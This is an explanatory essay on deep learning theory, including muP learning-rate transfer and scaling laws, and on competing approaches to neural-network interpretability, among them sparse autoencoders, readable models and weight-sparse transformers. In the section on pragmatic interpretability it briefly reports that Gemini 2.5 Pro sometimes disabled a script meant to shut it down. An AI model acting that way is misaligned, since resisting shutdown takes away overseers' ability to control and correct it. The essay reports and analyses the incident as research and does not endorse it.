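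Some of the evidence comes from simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, such as deep networks without ReLU steps. Their training still has some of the complexity of ordinary training because the weights in different layers multiply each other. Under suitable starting conditions, they learn the strongest relationship between inputs and outputs first, then the weaker ones in order. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complicated ones.

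Theorists also study what happens as layers become infinitely wide. Depending on how the initial weights scale with width, training can be "lazy", where the internal features barely change while the output improves, or "rich", where the features adapt to the data. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 200 neurons trained to match the output of a network of three. When they multiply the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grow and line up with the three neurons. When they multiply it by 30, the weights hardly change even though the loss falls.

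Other evidence comes from measuring the curvature of the loss during training. When researchers train typical networks on the full dataset at every step, the sharpest curvature rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays there. This value is the limit above which gradient descent moves away from a minimum. If the loss along one direction is a bowl with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots and lands further away than it started. Theorists can explain fairly well why the curvature stops rising, but for realistic networks they can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises.

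Finally, Simon and colleagues point out that image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests that one theory could cover many designs. They caution that whether different networks' internal representations appear to converge depends on how researchers measure similarity.

These results are still partial, and many of the exact ones concern networks that nobody would deploy. Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning. In the near term, they hope for "local theories" of small parts of the process, the most successful of which concerns how to set the learning rate.

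### Why the best learning rate changes with width

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training. Finding a good value takes many trial runs, which are too expensive with a very large network, so engineers would like to tune a small network and use the same learning rate for the large one. This works badly in an ordinary setup. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained a simple image classifier at widths from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer, and the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest.

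Their simplest example shows why. Take a network with one input x, n hidden neurons without ReLU, and one output, so that it computes VᵀUx. In the ordinary setup, the entries of U start as random numbers with variance 1 and those of V with variance 1/n, which gives the output a reasonable size. After one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, V becomes V + θU and U becomes U + θV, where θ depends on the error. The output is then

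(VᵀU + θUᵀU + θVᵀV + θ²UᵀV)x

The term UᵀU is a sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about 256 at width 256 and 4,096 at width 4,096. The same step therefore changes the wider network's output about 16 times as much. Dividing the learning rate by n would prevent this, but U would then barely learn, because its own update contributes only θVᵀV, which is about θ at any width. The two layers therefore need different learning rates.

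*u-μP* (2024) quotes a definition of a parametrization as "a rule for how to change hyperparameters when the widths of a ...". The maximal update parametrization, or μP, gives each kind of layer its own initial scale and learning rate so that an update has about the same effect on the activations at every width. In the example, V has initial variance 1/n² and learning rate 1/n, while U has learning rate n. The two problem terms become (θ/n)UᵀU and θnVᵀV, which are both approximately θ at any width.

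Large language models usually train with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate. For Adam, the rules as the width n grows are:

| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights and biases | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden weights | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |
| Output weights | proportional to 1/n² | proportional to 1/n |

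The ordinary setup uses the same learning rate for every layer and draws the initial output weights with variance proportional to 1/n. In transformers, μP also divides attention scores by the dimension of the vectors being compared instead of by its square root.

The rule for hidden weights follows from how a neuron sums its n inputs. With random initial weights, the terms partly cancel, so the sum grows only as √n, and a weight variance of 1/n keeps it steady. Gradient descent makes the updates correlate with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling, and the total grows as n. Going from width 256 to width 4,096 multiplies n by 16, so an engineer has to divide the hidden-layer learning rate by 16, for example from 0.008 to 0.0005. The output rate also falls by a factor of 16, and the input rate stays the same.

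### What happened when people used the rules

Yang and colleagues first tested the method on machine translation, using a network with 4 million weights to tune one with 40 million. With the same amount of computation, they could try 64 settings on the small network or five on the large one. Over 25 repetitions, the median translation score was 35.33 with μP and 35.00 when the large network was tuned directly. Copying settings from the small network without μP made training diverge. They then tuned BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, using a version with 13 million. BERT-large's test loss fell from 1.731 with the published settings to 1.683, and the whole search took about as much computation as training BERT-large once.

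Their largest test used a network of width 256, with about 40 million weights, to choose settings for a 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3 of width 4,096. Tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the final training run. The resulting model had a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and performed about as well across their evaluations as the original GPT-3 with 13 billion weights. However, the rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, and the μP model used more precise arithmetic. The experiment therefore shows that good settings can be found with little compute, but not how much of the improvement came from μP.

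Even so, mathematical analysis made it possible to tune large networks with less compute, and probably made the networks better, without anyone knowing what a single weight represented. This supports Lillicrap and Kording's view that the recipe is the useful thing to understand. It also counters part of LeCun's case for putting engineering before theory, since Yang and colleagues derived the rules from a theory of infinitely wide networks.

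That theory did not fully explain why the method is useful. The best learning rate must settle at a small width while the loss keeps improving at larger widths, since there would be no reason to train the large network if the loss settled too. Yang and colleagues observed this difference and called it a puzzle. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) makes the condition more precise. The best learning rate must converge quickly enough relative to the loss, so a proof that it eventually converges is not enough.

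Later experiments support the method but complicate the explanation of why it works. Researchers have since studied μP in models of up to 10 billion parameters, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). But *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that a core assumption of μP, about how updates line up with a layer's inputs, fails early in training. In its experiments on LLaMA language models, good transfer depended on a particular form of weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

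The usual form of weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is the strength of the decay. With η at 0.008 and λ at 0.1, a step removes 0.08 per cent of each weight. When μP divides η by 16, the step removes only 0.005 per cent. Independent weight decay multiplies by 1 − λ, with a suitably smaller λ, so the shrinkage stays the same when η changes. In the LLaMA experiments, this overrode μP's scaling of the updates and kept learning stable across widths. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites research in which μP works mainly early in training unless engineers adjust the weight decay. Yang and colleagues had already warned that weight decay does not transfer, but the newer result goes further, since it implies that μP's success in long runs may depend on weight decay that counteracts μP's own scaling rule.

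The best learning rate also depends on training length. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) finds that μP transfers the best peak learning rate across widths, but that longer runs need a lower one. It divides the rate by the cube root of the factor by which training length increases, so a run four times as long needs a rate about 1.6 times lower. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) also finds that the best rate falls with longer training, and improves performance at scale by correcting for this.

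Transfer across depth is less certain. Yang and colleagues found that it failed for one common arrangement of the transformer, and *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports continuing disagreement in the literature. It also finds no transfer in nGPT, a transformer variant, without the new scaling rules it derives, and it describes a rival parametrization that drops some of μP's alignment assumptions and does no worse in practice. Engineers can therefore rely more on the general idea of scaling each layer separately than on the original argument for one exact set of rules.

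### Scaling laws

Scaling laws explain even less, although they are even more useful for prediction. Within a family of architectures, the final loss falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data or computation. For computation C, the loss is roughly proportional to C^(−α). If α were 0.05, ten times as much computation would lower the loss by about 11 per cent. Developers can fit the curve to small runs, estimate the loss of a large one, and decide how to divide their budget.

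Nobody can yet reliably calculate α from a description of the data and the architecture. Some theorists attribute its value to the structure of the data, others to superposition, and Simon and colleagues consider the question open. They compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws, which described planetary orbits before anyone could explain them. A scaling law also describes a network only by its loss, and two networks with the same loss could be good at different things or reach the same answers by different computations.

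### Which algorithm did the network learn?

The main objection to this approach is that a theory of training describes what networks have in common, while people often want to know what one network has learned. The μP rules are the same whether a transformer learns French or chess. In Caruana's pneumonia example, researchers knew the architecture, the loss and the learning rule exactly, but they could not have worked out from these that the network associated asthma with lower risk. Hasson and colleagues could correctly answer that the false rule was in the data, but people had the data all along and noticed the problem only when they saw the rule in a readable model.

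Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics will be "too low-level" to answer questions about meaning on its own, because nobody can mathematically define, say, the difference between pictures of dogs and cats. They leave such questions to mechanistic interpretability, which they call the biology of deep learning, and they call learning mechanics its physics.

They also argue that interpretability needs a theory of training. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that features are directions, that circuits occupy identifiable parts of a network, and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could show when and why these assumptions hold. It could also explain why a circuit forms at all, much as evolution explains an animal's anatomy. Circuits also give theorists something definite to explain, and several have already modeled how networks come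 to solve modular addition the way they do.

Lillicrap and Kording would answer that if a network's knowledge has no short description, a theory of training can't be faulted for not providing one, and the training recipe is the most that people can hope to understand. Simon and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect that within ten years the field will have a formal definition of the features that networks learn.

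## The case for looking inside trained networks

An engineer could not use a theory of training to find out what a particular network has learned. Christopher Potts of Stanford argues that finding out is worthwhile, even for people who mainly want better models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers the objections he hears most often. He wrote the essay for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, which both have a stake in the field.

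Potts is wary of dismissing any line of research because he has seen people dismiss neural networks, text generation and reinforcement learning shortly before each became central to AI. This history is a good reason to let interpretability researchers continue, but it is weak evidence that they will succeed, because people tend to forget the dismissed fields that never produced much.

### Networks as organisms

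Potts argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", and biologists have not given up on understanding living things. This is a reply to two groups of sceptics. Some think that quality and interpretability conflict, so the best models will always be opaque. Others think that faithful explanations grow with the systems they explain, until they are too complicated to use.

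Chris Olah compares deep learning with biology in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a rough note that he warns he might not stand by. He says that analogies with physics encourage researchers to take a broader view, while analogies with biology encourage them to examine internal structure. He compares people who study the inside of networks to early anatomists, who described what they found before they had a theory to organise it.

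Olah has some reason to expect that studying one network will help researchers understand others. Separately trained networks often form the same features and circuits, much as bats and dolphins evolved echolocation separately. For example, every vision network he had studied contained neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse detail. But some of the largest networks had split this detector into several more specialised ones, so descriptions may get longer as networks grow.

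Networks also contain repeated patterns. Olah reports that one of them, called equivariance, can simplify circuits in the early layers of vision networks by as much as a factor of 50. In this pattern, neurons are transformed copies of each other, such as the same detector at different orientations. Suppose ten line detectors at evenly spaced orientations each connect to ten curve detectors at the same ten orientations, which gives 100 weights to explain. If each weight depends only on the angle between the two detectors, ten numbers describe all 100 weights exactly.

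Olah counts access to all the weights as an advantage over neuroscience. One disadvantage he notes is that biologists' methods for finding such patterns usually assume that most possible connections are absent, which is not true of ordinary neural networks.

Biology gives us more reason to hope for partial explanations of neural networks than for complete ones. Nobody has a compact account of everything that happens in a human cell, but doctors can treat diabetes with insulin because they understand one part of the system well enough.

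### What analysis is worth

Another objection is that AI is an engineering discipline, which advances through results rather than understanding. A milder version, close to LeCun's position, is that trying things is currently more efficient than developing theories. Potts accepts that this may be a sensible reason for caution about investing in interpretability, but says anyone who takes this view should hope somebody else does the analysis. He compares AI researchers who reject theory to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear.

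Potts is less patient with the claim that interpretability is, by definition, only analysis. He says that the best techniques can directly improve models, and that sceptics who exclude this work from the field define it too narrowly.

He then answers the charge that interpretability has not improved anything. He lists several gains, including better image classifiers and language-model architectures, and argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. His definition of analysis includes informal work that relies on intuition and trial and error, which makes it too broad to be much use. If every look at a failing model counts as interpretability, the field is almost certain to help, but that doesn't help a laboratory decide whether to fund the detailed study of circuits. "All" is also an exaggeration, since Shazeer had no explanation for why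 his GLU variants worked.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues also defend the field in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, but more cautiously. They cite research showing that interpretability papers have mainly conceptual influence, and that most citations do not credit them with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. They also cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. They concede that, for many lines of research, the field lacks decisive evidence that its methods beat the alternatives with little extra effort.

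Orgad and colleagues think analysis has most to offer on problems that scaling does not solve. Hallucinations, bias and vulnerability to small changes in the input persist in larger models, and sometimes get worse. Ordinary tests detect these failures but do not explain them. The failures may not be fundamental, since they could still disappear in later generations of models. But while more computation is not fixing them, a laboratory gives up less by studying them instead of scaling further.

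### From a failure to a general method

The bitter lesson seems to imply that anything people learn from a network will end up in a specialised system that scaling later overtakes. Potts denies that methods informed by interpretability have to be specialised. His example is positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each token is. He says researchers improved them by studying where models failed, with "no human priors".

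In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a neural network to steer a Humvee by having it copy his own driving. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), the network seemed to work until the Humvee approached a bridge and suddenly swerved. Pomerleau eventually discovered that the network had been using roadside grass to judge the direction of the road, so it failed at the bridge.

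An engineer could respond by writing a special rule for bridges, which would put human knowledge of driving into the system and help only on bridges. Alternatively, she could hide random parts of every training image so that the network could not rely on a single cue. This method contains no information about roads, so she could also try it on a network that reads X-rays. She would be using a diagnosis about driving to choose a general remedy, and the network would still learn for itself which cues to use, as Sutton would want.

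"No human priors" is still too strong, because hiding parts of the image relies on an assumption, supplied by people, that the remaining parts usually contain enough information. That assumption is much less specific than a rule about bridges.

Pomerleau also found the problem by testing the network's responses to many images, without working out a circuit from its weights, so his case supports analysis in Potts's broad sense. Studying internals is worth the extra effort only if it finds such faults faster or finds ones that tests miss.

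### Amodei's case

Amodei argues for interpretability mainly on grounds of safety, but he also argues that it would make models more useful. Companies avoid language models for some financial and safety-critical work because they cannot put firm limits on the models' errors. If interpretability provided those limits, companies could use the same models for more work. Some lenders cannot use an opaque model at all because the law requires them to explain mortgage decisions. And a network that predicts DNA or protein data accurately may teach biologists little unless someone can extract the pattern it has found.

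He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a wide range of problems along with a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. He also acknowledged a gap between theory and practical value. Researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, but he expected a model to contain millions.

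Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately put a fault into a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help find a fault, but not that the teams needed them. Potts admits that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer, and that most gains in safety have come from elsewhere.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

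In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability has the wrong goal. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If an explanation that short existed, they argue, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly says that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

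They add that any short explanation leaves out the unusual cases that much of a model's complexity exists to handle. An explanation that covers only typical inputs would fail on unusual ones, where an engineer most needs it.

The argument about size proves only that almost no terabyte file has an exact description one kilobyte long. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 texts of that length, and each can specify at most one file exactly. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so there are 2^8,000,000,000,000 files of that size. But training does not pick weights at random, and an explanation can describe a procedure without listing the stored facts, as with the telephone directory. Researchers could also use an explanation as long as a book, or a searchable catalogue of mechanisms, as biologists do.

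Hendrycks and Hiscott's other argument is that the field has a poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to the answer, barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

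Saliency maps are a weak example because they link outputs to inputs without tracing a mechanism. The other cases are more damaging because they show that an explanation can look convincing on the examples used to find it and fail on others. Researchers therefore have to test explanations on new data.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support looking inside networks through representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and which Hendrycks has helped to develop. In a simple version, a researcher runs a model on two contrasting prompts and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Adding the difference to the activations in later runs strengthens the property that distinguishes the prompts. This can change a model's behaviour even if no one knows which circuit is responsible.

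They work at this level partly because models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. That finding also weakens their argument about size, because it suggests that much of the terabyte makes little difference to most of what the model does.

### Partial understanding and measurable results

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to try to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team gives up that goal and proposes to judge research by its results on concrete tasks. It cites superposition and self-repair among the obstacles, and says models have become harder to analyse as they write longer answers and use outside tools.

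The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was decisive. The team spent much of 2024 measuring how accurately they could reconstruct activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew whether a somewhat smaller error made the autoencoders more useful. The team learned more from a practical test. It had predicted that a classifier using a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but the prediction was largely false. The team still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that researchers did not know to look for.

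The team now recommends "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on today's models that indicate progress towards a larger goal. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first and, after about two weeks of open exploration, to look for a task that can confirm their findings.

One project that the team supervised concerns performance directly. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model, which had received extra training in working through problems, with the base model it came from. At each token they measured how far the two models' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

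Σ p · log(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the reasoning model and the base model give to each possible next token. If both give "Wait" a probability of 0.6, that token adds nothing to the sum. If the base model gives it only 0.02, it adds 0.6 × log 30, or about 2.

The big differences between the base model and the reasoning model came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. After that opening word, the base model could continue reasonably well. Venhoff and Arcuschin therefore let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

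Much of what the model learned from the extra training was therefore when to use an ability it already had. This explanation is incomplete, because the reasoning model still determined when to use the ability, and nobody had explained how. But an engineer can use it to identify which skill to train.

Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and cannot rule out that it would work with more time and money. The team disagrees internally about how much research should follow curiosity alone, and it accepts that work on new architectures needs longer than two weeks. A commenter on the post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

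The pragmatic approach also offers only limited support for studying internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and confirmed this by rewording the prompt. The team no longer thinks that methods using a model's internals are inherently more rigorous.

### What full access provides

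Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues, as Potts does, that perfect access and unlimited experiments should make networks easier to understand than living things. A researcher can run a network on the same input a thousand times and change one activation each time, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Full access does make explanations much easier to test, but it does not guarantee that a short explanation exists.

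Amodei lists cellular automata among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. In a cellular automaton called Rule 30, each row of black and white cells determines the next. A cell turns black if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. Although a person designed this closed, deterministic system and its rule fits in a sentence, nobody knows a general way to predict the middle cell of a distant row without computing the rows before it.

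Potts's description also fits neural networks imperfectly. People design the architecture and training procedure but not the weights. In 2016, the computer scientist Jeff Clune told Scientific American that people make these networks but are "no closer to understanding them than we are a human brain". Researchers have since explained some circuits, but building the networks did not provide those explanations. "Closed" and "deterministic" describe a single calculation of the next token's probabilities, but a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random and receives new input from users and tools.

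Whether short explanations exist therefore depends on what training produces. In a footnote, Google DeepMind suggests that networks have some legible structure that drives their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. It thinks researchers have made progress on the legible structure but little on the heuristics. If so, Potts is right that people can explain important parts of a network, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that these explanations will miss many unusual cases.

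For someone who wants better performance, the parts of a network that an explanation leaves out matter most if they want to replace the network with a program written from that explanation. The program would lack the network's messy heuristics and probably perform worse. An engineer who changes the architecture or the training can leave those heuristics to gradient descent and needs to understand only the part she wants to improve.

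It is unclear how much of the most capable models people can understand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that results from the ambitious approach still come mainly from small, controlled settings and may not carry over to frontier models. Goodfire, whose business depends on the answer, concedes that nobody knows exactly how much of a model's behaviour people will ever be able to explain.

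## Networks built to be readable, and what that costs

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) for using only models that people can read, instead of explaining a network after training. Rudin objects to the common practice of using a second, simpler model to explain the first. Nobody would need the original if the simpler model matched it exactly. If the two agree on 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a user cannot tell which cases those are.

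Rudin usually calls a model interpretable if people have constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what they already know about the subject. For example, an engineer might require the predicted risk that a cable will fail to rise with the cable's age, or limit the model to five rules. Rudin does not think one definition could work for every field.

### Tables of meaningful facts

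Rudin rejects the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table that lists each person's age and number of arrests. On data like this, she says, neural networks often do no better than short lists of rules or simple weighted sums, if the data is well prepared.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors into account. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by searching for the list that minimises

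(fraction of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS uses mathematical results to discard most of them unseen, and it found the best list for data from a Florida county in under a minute.

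The short list also gives people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If the people filling in a COMPAS form get 1 per cent of the entries wrong, and the mistakes are independent, a form with 130 entries has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one. Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure this disadvantage of the longer model unless the test data contain the same mistakes.

A 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO gave a similar result. Entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted a readable additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each factor. She reports that it performed as well as the black boxes, and it won one of the competition's prizes.

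Readable models helped improve predictions in a project to forecast failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included repair tickets written in free text and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team improved its predictions much more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and processing the data again. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse, with few features. A benchmark with a fixed dataset would not show this gain, since it lets people change only the algorithm.

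These examples come largely from Rudin's own projects, and she is unusually good at building such models. They also concern outcomes that depend heavily on factors missing from the data. Whether someone is arrested again may depend on a job offer or a chance meeting, so a complicated model can do little better than a simple one that uses age and criminal history. Predicting a missing word in a sentence is different, because the rest of the text often contains many more clues for a complicated model to use.

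### Why some accurate models might be readable

Rudin's general argument starts with a dataset's Rashomon set, which she defines as all the models whose accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the best. Because the data are finite, many models that make different predictions can fit them about equally well. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains some functions that simpler functions can closely approximate. Those simpler functions then belong to the set too, and a person may be able to read one of them.

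Her evidence is indirect. Very different algorithms, such as neural networks and collections of decision trees, often score about the same on the same data, as one would expect if the set were large. She presents the argument as a theory and concedes that a readable model could exist but be hard to find.

The argument is weaker for the largest datasets. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a readable model that scores one point lower may not be worse. With a million test cases the standard error is 0.04 points, and the same gap is real. Developers of language models have enough text to measure very small differences in loss, and they care about those differences. A language model may still have many equally good sets of weights, but that doesn't make it likely that one of them is short enough to read.

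Rudin treats images and speech separately because a single pixel or sound sample means nothing on its own. She agrees that the choice of algorithm matters for such data and that deep learning has brought major gains. For vision, she claims only that people can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy.

### Prototypes and named concepts in photographs

Her example is a network for identifying birds, which she developed with Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and others. They added a prototype layer to the end of an ordinary image network. During training, this layer selects parts of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results for each species. If the head has a similarity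 of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and the throat has a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 1, the sparrow's score is 2.3.

Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they came from, although they are harder to train. However, only their last step is readable. A person can see that the network matched one bird's head to another's. But the similarity score comes from the ordinary layers underneath, so the person can't see whether the match was due to the colour, the shape of the beak or the blurred leaves behind the head.

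A concept bottleneck model makes its predictions from concepts that people have chosen. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). In a model that identifies birds, the first part of the network turns a photograph into scores for concepts such as "red wing" or "hooked beak", and the second part names the species from those scores alone. A person who notices that the network has got the wing colour wrong can correct that score and see how the answer changes. Most of the extra work is human labour, because someone has to label the concepts in the training data.

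Koh and colleagues found the design about as accurate as ordinary networks at grading arthritis in knee X-rays and slightly less accurate at identifying birds. They judged readability by how well the concept scores agreed with human labels and by whether correcting the scores improved the answers.

A concept score can match its labels and still contain information about something other than the named concept, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose two species both have red wings, and no concept on the list distinguishes them. Training can push the "red wing" score to 0.99 for one species and 0.91 for the other. Both scores correctly indicate red wings, but the second part of the network can treat anything above 0.95 as the first species. The score now also contains information about another feature, such as the tail, and a person reading it wouldn't know.

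One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. Another is to train the two parts separately, with the second part learning from human labels, so that it cannot learn to use small differences between scores. Both prevent this particular problem, but in the example they also make the two species impossible to distinguish. Researchers have therefore tried adding an extra, unnamed channel for whatever the concepts leave out. This can restore the accuracy, but an important part of the answer may then depend on the one channel that nobody can interpret.

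How much accuracy a network loses to a bottleneck therefore depends on whether people listed the right concepts. Doctors have studied arthritic knees for a long time and know what to look for. Nobody has such a list for next-word prediction, and Sutton's objection applies almost exactly there, because a list would fix human ideas about the subject in the network before it had learned anything.

### Layers derived from an objective

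White-box transformers avoid this objection because nobody chooses their concepts. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues introduced the best-known one, CRATE, in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023). They first wrote down what a good internal representation should look like, then derived the layers from it. In simplified form, the network should maximise

R(Z) − R_c(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

where Z holds the vectors for all the tokens, which for an image are small patches. R measures roughly how many bits it takes to store these vectors to a given precision, so a high value means that they are varied. R_c measures the bits needed if each vector lies close to one of a few simple subspaces (flat regions with few dimensions), and the network should make it small. The last term counts the nonzero entries, and λ sets its importance.

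Each layer approximates two steps towards this goal. The first reduces R_c by pulling similar tokens together. This step closely resembles attention, except that each head uses one matrix where an ordinary head uses separate ones for queries, keys and values. The second step makes the vectors sparse by subtracting a threshold and applying ReLU. With a threshold of 0.3, the entries 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.6 and 0. Gradient descent still learns the subspaces and the directions in which the vectors become sparse.

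On ImageNet, CRATE was slightly less accurate than standard vision transformers with a similar number of weights. Its designers measured compression and sparsity from layer to layer to test whether the layers worked as derived. Lillicrap and Kording would recognise the derivation as a kind of understanding, since it explains the purpose of every operation in the architecture. But it does not explain what the network has learned. For example, an engineer knows that a CRATE layer removes small entries, but not whether a particular entry stands for wheels or wet fur.

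### Transformers with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make learned weights readable by training transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. They suspected that an ordinary, dense network approximates a much larger and tidier sparse one through superposition. If each neuron can connect to only a few others, the network is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

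After every step of gradient descent, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with a dense network, and the program gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps, in most runs over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The program also sets about three quarters of the activations to zero at each point where it measures them.

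The models learned to predict Python code that language models had written for the purpose. To measure readability, Gao and colleagues devised 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string that began with a double quotation mark should end with a double or a single one. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still perform it when they froze everything else at its average activation. They required a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent, and counted the connections in that part.

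At equal loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Freezing the circuit instead of the rest of the network badly damaged performance on the task. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary by this test.

### How one circuit closes a string

The simplest circuit Gao and colleagues describe chooses the closing quotation mark. They show all nine of its connections. Early in the network, a layer of ordinary neurons produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.

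A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second, the type signal, to the end of the string. Suppose the head places 90 per cent of its attention on the opening mark, where the type signal is +1 for double and −1 for single. It then copies +0.9 or −0.9 to the end of the string. A positive number raises the score of the double mark, and a negative one raises the score of the single mark.

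The four central components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think this is few enough that someone could have found the mechanism by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about their other circuits. The components that determine whether the network closes a flat or a nested list have 283 such connections, and some components that they left out of their description have 1,217 more.

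That second circuit gives the best evidence that the explanations are useful. The network detects opening brackets and averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and a high average indicates a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 50 tokens give only 0.04. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would misclassify a long nested list as flat, and the complete network did, as did dense models of similar ability. An engineer who knew about the averaging could look for a change that makes the count independent of length.

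The researchers spent about a day working out each of three circuits by hand, and they had picked ones that looked simple. Even in sparse models, circuits for harder tasks often spread a concept over several neurons that also do other things.

### How the trade-off changes with size

When researchers allow these models fewer nonzero weights but keep their total size fixed, the circuits shrink but the models predict code less well. When they widen the models but keep the number of nonzero weights fixed, the circuits shrink and the models predict code better.

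Doubling the width gives each internal matrix four times as many positions. With the same number of nonzero weights, each neuron has on average half as many connections, so its role is easier to trace. Training can also place those weights in more ways, so the network can express more.

The improvement takes extra computation and memory, though, because the training program still computes and stores values for all the positions that end up as zero. Training for longer lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues could not get past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey.

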